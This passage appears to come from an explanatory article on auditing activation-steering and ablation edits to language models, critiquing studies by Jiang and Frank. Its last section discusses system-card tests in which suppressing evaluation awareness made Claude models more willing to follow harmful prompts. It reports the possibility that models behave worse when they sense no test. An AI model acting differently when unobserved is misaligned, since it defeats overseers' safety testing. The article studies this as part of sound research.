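For an edit that removes unnecessary warnings, suitable controls might be directions for formality, medical topics or sentence length, extracted with the same settings. If ablating the formality direction removes as many warnings as ablating the "caution direction", the drop in warnings doesn't justify the "caution" label.

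### Fresh prompts and repeated samples

An audit should run the edit on prompts that differ from the contrast prompts in wording as well as content, because a direction can still respond to new prompts when removing it has much less effect. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studied SAE latents for names in GPT-2 by having the model complete sentences of the form "When Mary and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to". Removing a latent lowered the model's preference for the correct name by an average of 0.89 logits. When the sentence structure was changed, the latents still fired strongly, but the drop was only 0.42 logits. For one name, it fell from 0.85 to 0.08.

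Some fresh prompts should reverse the situation that the edit targets. Luo and colleagues tested their vector on 64 facts, each with one prompt where the user was wrong and one where the user was right. They used two models and two scoring methods. Steering improved the scores in all four combinations when the user was wrong, but lowered them in three of the four when the user was right, which suggests that the vector made the model contradict people.

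An audit has to repeat each random step separately. Sampling several replies per prompt shows how much the wording of replies varies under one direction. To measure how much the direction itself varies, the auditor has to redraw the contrast prompts and extract it again, because even a hundred replies from one direction don't show how different the next direction would be.

### What "Refit the Probe" found

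Even a direction that beats every control may not be necessary. Jiang's June 2026 paper shows this with small models trained on three tasks, where the correct answer is known at every token. In Parity, the model tracks whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In S₃, it tracks which of six possible orders three objects are in as they swap places. In Dyck-2, it tracks how deeply a sequence of brackets is nested, from 0 to 10.

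The models had four layers and activations of 128 entries. Jiang used five architectures, including a transformer and Mamba, and trained each on every task with four random seeds, for 60 models in all. The test had four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to read the answer from the activations at one layer.
2. Ablate the probe's direction at that layer while the model runs.
3. Measure how far the model's accuracy on the task falls.
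4. Train a new probe on the ablated activations.

A large fall after ablation does not prove that the model needed what the probe detected, because a new probe may detect it just as well afterwards. Step 4 checks for this, but the usual test stops after step 3 and treats the fall as proof. In the Dyck-2 transformer, the new probe scored 1.000, the same as the original. In Mamba on Parity, the score was 0.987 before ablation and 0.988 after. In 58 of the 60 models, the new probe scored within 0.02 of the original.

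This isn't surprising by itself for Dyck-2, since one direction can hardly separate 11 depths. But new probes also recovered after Jiang removed all the directions the original probe used.

The falls in accuracy were not just a result of deleting a lot of variance. For each of four cases, Jiang drew 10,000 random directions and kept the 200 closest in variance to the probe's direction. These are the average falls in accuracy, in percent:

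| Model and task | Probe direction | 200 matched controls |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba, Parity | 19.2 | 0.0003 |
| Transformer, Parity | 32.3 | −0.0002 |
| Mamba, Dyck-2 | 69.0 | 0.0034 |
| Transformer, Dyck-2 | 64.5 | 0.0001 |

Ablating the probe direction did more damage than any of the 200 controls in every case. A new probe could still decode the answer afterward, even though beating every control would usually count as excellent evidence.

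Some of the controls may have been poor matches. Jiang aimed for control directions with a variance within 20% of the probe direction's, but widened that range when too few candidates matched, and in most cases the probe direction had tens of times the variance of a typical random one. The size of the falls is also uncertain, because the main text puts them at no more than 4.9% for Parity and close to a third for Dyck-2.

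### Why a fall in performance doesn't prove necessity

Jiang explains the result with an activation that stores the same information twice, as (y, y). If the probe reads the first entry, ablation leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second. If later layers use only the first entry, performance collapses even though the information is still there. If they use the second, as in Guo and colleagues' similar example, nothing changes. The fall in performance shows which copy the model was using, but not whether the model could do without the information, which the edit never removed.

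A small drop in accuracy is no more conclusive than a large one. According to Jiang's main text, ablating one direction barely reduced accuracy on Parity and S₃. Jiang also removed probe directions one after another, training a new probe each time, until no linear probe beat chance or 100 directions were gone. On the same two tasks, ablating all of these directions together removed 78% to 98% of the models' accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while ablating the same number of random directions removed at most 4%.

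The exception was Mamba on Parity, where the loss averaged 46% and varied widely between seeds. In one of those models, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe to chance without hurting performance at all, so the model's performance evidently didn't depend on a linear copy of the answer at that layer.

On Dyck-2, removing 100 random directions out of 128 also did severe damage, so comparing the effects of removing 32 is fairer. In the transformer, removing 32 probe directions eliminated 83% of the accuracy above chance, while removing 32 random ones eliminated 4%. Jiang also tested larger pretrained models with 130 and 160 million parameters. The losses on Parity were 89% and 71%, but the procedure usually used up its 256 directions before new probes fell to chance.

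These are toy tasks, and Jiang edited one layer at a time. Unlike ablating a probe direction, ablating a difference of means closes the whole mean gap on the contrast prompts, so refitting a probe on those prompts at the same layer is a weak test. An auditor should instead refit probes on fresh prompts and at later layers, where the model may have rebuilt the signal. If those probes succeed, the information survived, even if the behaviour disappeared.

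Munigety found a milder version of this with the name latents. Removing one latent reduced the preference for its own name and barely affected other names. But GPT-2 still gave the correct name on 98% of prompts after Munigety removed 15 latents at once.

### An audit of the political-refusal study

Frank's March 2026 study gives enough detail for readers to check all three claims. In the study, an edited Qwen3 8B sometimes replaced Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor. Frank computed a difference of means at the last token between 24 prompts on politically sensitive Chinese topics and 24 control prompts on other subjects.

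**Does the edit work?** Frank tested 180 conditions on Qwen3 8B, combining five strengths, 12 layers and three types of direction. None of them is directional ablation as defined here, because ordinary ablation has a strength of 1 and the tested strengths ran from 2 to 20. An activation with 6 units along the direction ends up with 0 after ordinary ablation, but with −6 at a strength of 2 and −114 at a strength of 20.

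Refusals about Tiananmen fell from about 100% to zero. Frank acknowledges that four of the eight Tiananmen prompts were in both the set used to choose the edit's strength and the test set, which creates a clear risk of selection bias. A second run kept the sets separate, with two prompts for choosing the strength and ten for testing. Frank concludes that this resolves the problem, but the unedited model refused none of the ten test prompts, so the edit had no refusals to reduce. At two of the six layers, the edited model refused one of the ten.

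A direction extracted from a broader set of political prompts had a much smaller effect. It lowered refusals on 72 prompts from 23.6% to about 18.4%, a difference of three or four replies. For three other models, human raters judged 15 of 32 replies accurate before the political edit and 17 of 32 after it. The evidence that the edit works is strong only for a narrow set of prompts in one model, where it often replaced refusals with false statements.

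**Is the effect specific to the direction?** Frank ablated directions for sentiment and formality and a random direction at six layers in each of five models. Converted from percentages to numbers of replies, the results were:

| Model | Refusals before ablation | Largest change from any control |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 17 of 72 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6 of 48 | 3 |
| GLM-4 9B | 5 of 48 | 2 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 3 of 48 | 4 |
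| DeepSeek R1 7B | 2 of 48 | 2 |

Frank reports that the political direction eliminated refusals in every model, while no control changed them by more than 8.3 percentage points. But DeepSeek had only two refusals to eliminate, and a control also changed two replies. In Phi-4, a control raised refusals from three to seven, which the paper describes as a single prompt changing. The models refused too rarely for this test to distinguish the political direction from the controls.

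Qwen3 8B had enough refusals, but the claim of complete elimination conflicts with the fall to 18.4% unless the two results come from different directions or strengths. The controls include unrelated concepts, which many studies omit. They would have been stronger if they had been matched for the size of the edit and had included more than one random direction.

Frank shows that perfect probe accuracy on the training prompts is not evidence that the direction represents political sensitivity, because probes also reached 100% on randomly shuffled labels. Probes tested on topics they hadn't seen scored 94% to 100% at their best layers, which is much better evidence that the direction captures something general.

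The probe could be detecting Chinese subjects rather than political sensitivity. The sensitive prompts all concern Chinese politics and the controls don't, so such a probe would also do well on a new sensitive topic. Removing a signal for Chinese subjects might explain why Qwen3 8B moved a Chinese event to Hawaii. Harmless questions about Chinese cooking or geography would help separate the two explanations.

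Frank also resampled the contrast prompts 1,000 times. In Qwen3 8B, the rebuilt directions had cosines above 0.95 with the original from layer 12 onwards. In GLM-4 9B, they were only 0.55 to 0.80. At 0.55, ablating one direction leaves 70% of an activation along the other, so GLM-4's "political direction" depends heavily on which prompts are sampled.

### A check on a developer's system card

Developers also edit internal representations when they test their own models. *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), the document in which Anthropic describes the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic reports that it "inhibited internal vector representations related to evaluation awareness", meaning the model's awareness that it is being tested, and then measured how the model's behaviour changed.

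Public accounts of this work and of a similar test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) cover several items on the disclosure list:

| Item | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Texts about evaluation and texts about deployment | Pairs such as "The following is a fiction/real scenario" |
| Source of the vectors | Differences between activations | Activation differences and SAE latents |
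| Main result | Modest increases in misuse and in following harmful system prompts | Less talk of being tested |

The details for Opus 4.6 come from *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* and a summary of a replication by gentic.news. The details for Sonnet 4.5 come from *Tim Hua's Shortform*. An auditor would next check the system cards for the layer, token position, number of pairs, strength and control vectors.

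Whether the Opus 4.6 edit worked depends on the measure. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, the edit made the model mention being tested less often but had little effect on its unstated awareness of being tested.

The increase in misuse also has two possible explanations. The model may behave worse when it doesn't detect a test, in which case ordinary safety tests would overstate its safety. Or, as the same commentary suggests, detecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, so the edit may have impaired that recognition. Asking the edited model to judge whether requests are harmful, without answering them, would help distinguish between these explanations.

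The replication applied the same approach to GLM-5, an open model, and gentic.news reports that control vectors built from unrelated contrast pairs also shifted the results. So a change in behaviour after steering doesn't by itself show that evaluation awareness caused the change. The result may not carry over to Claude, and outsiders can't check directly because rebuilding the original vectors requires access to Claude's activations.
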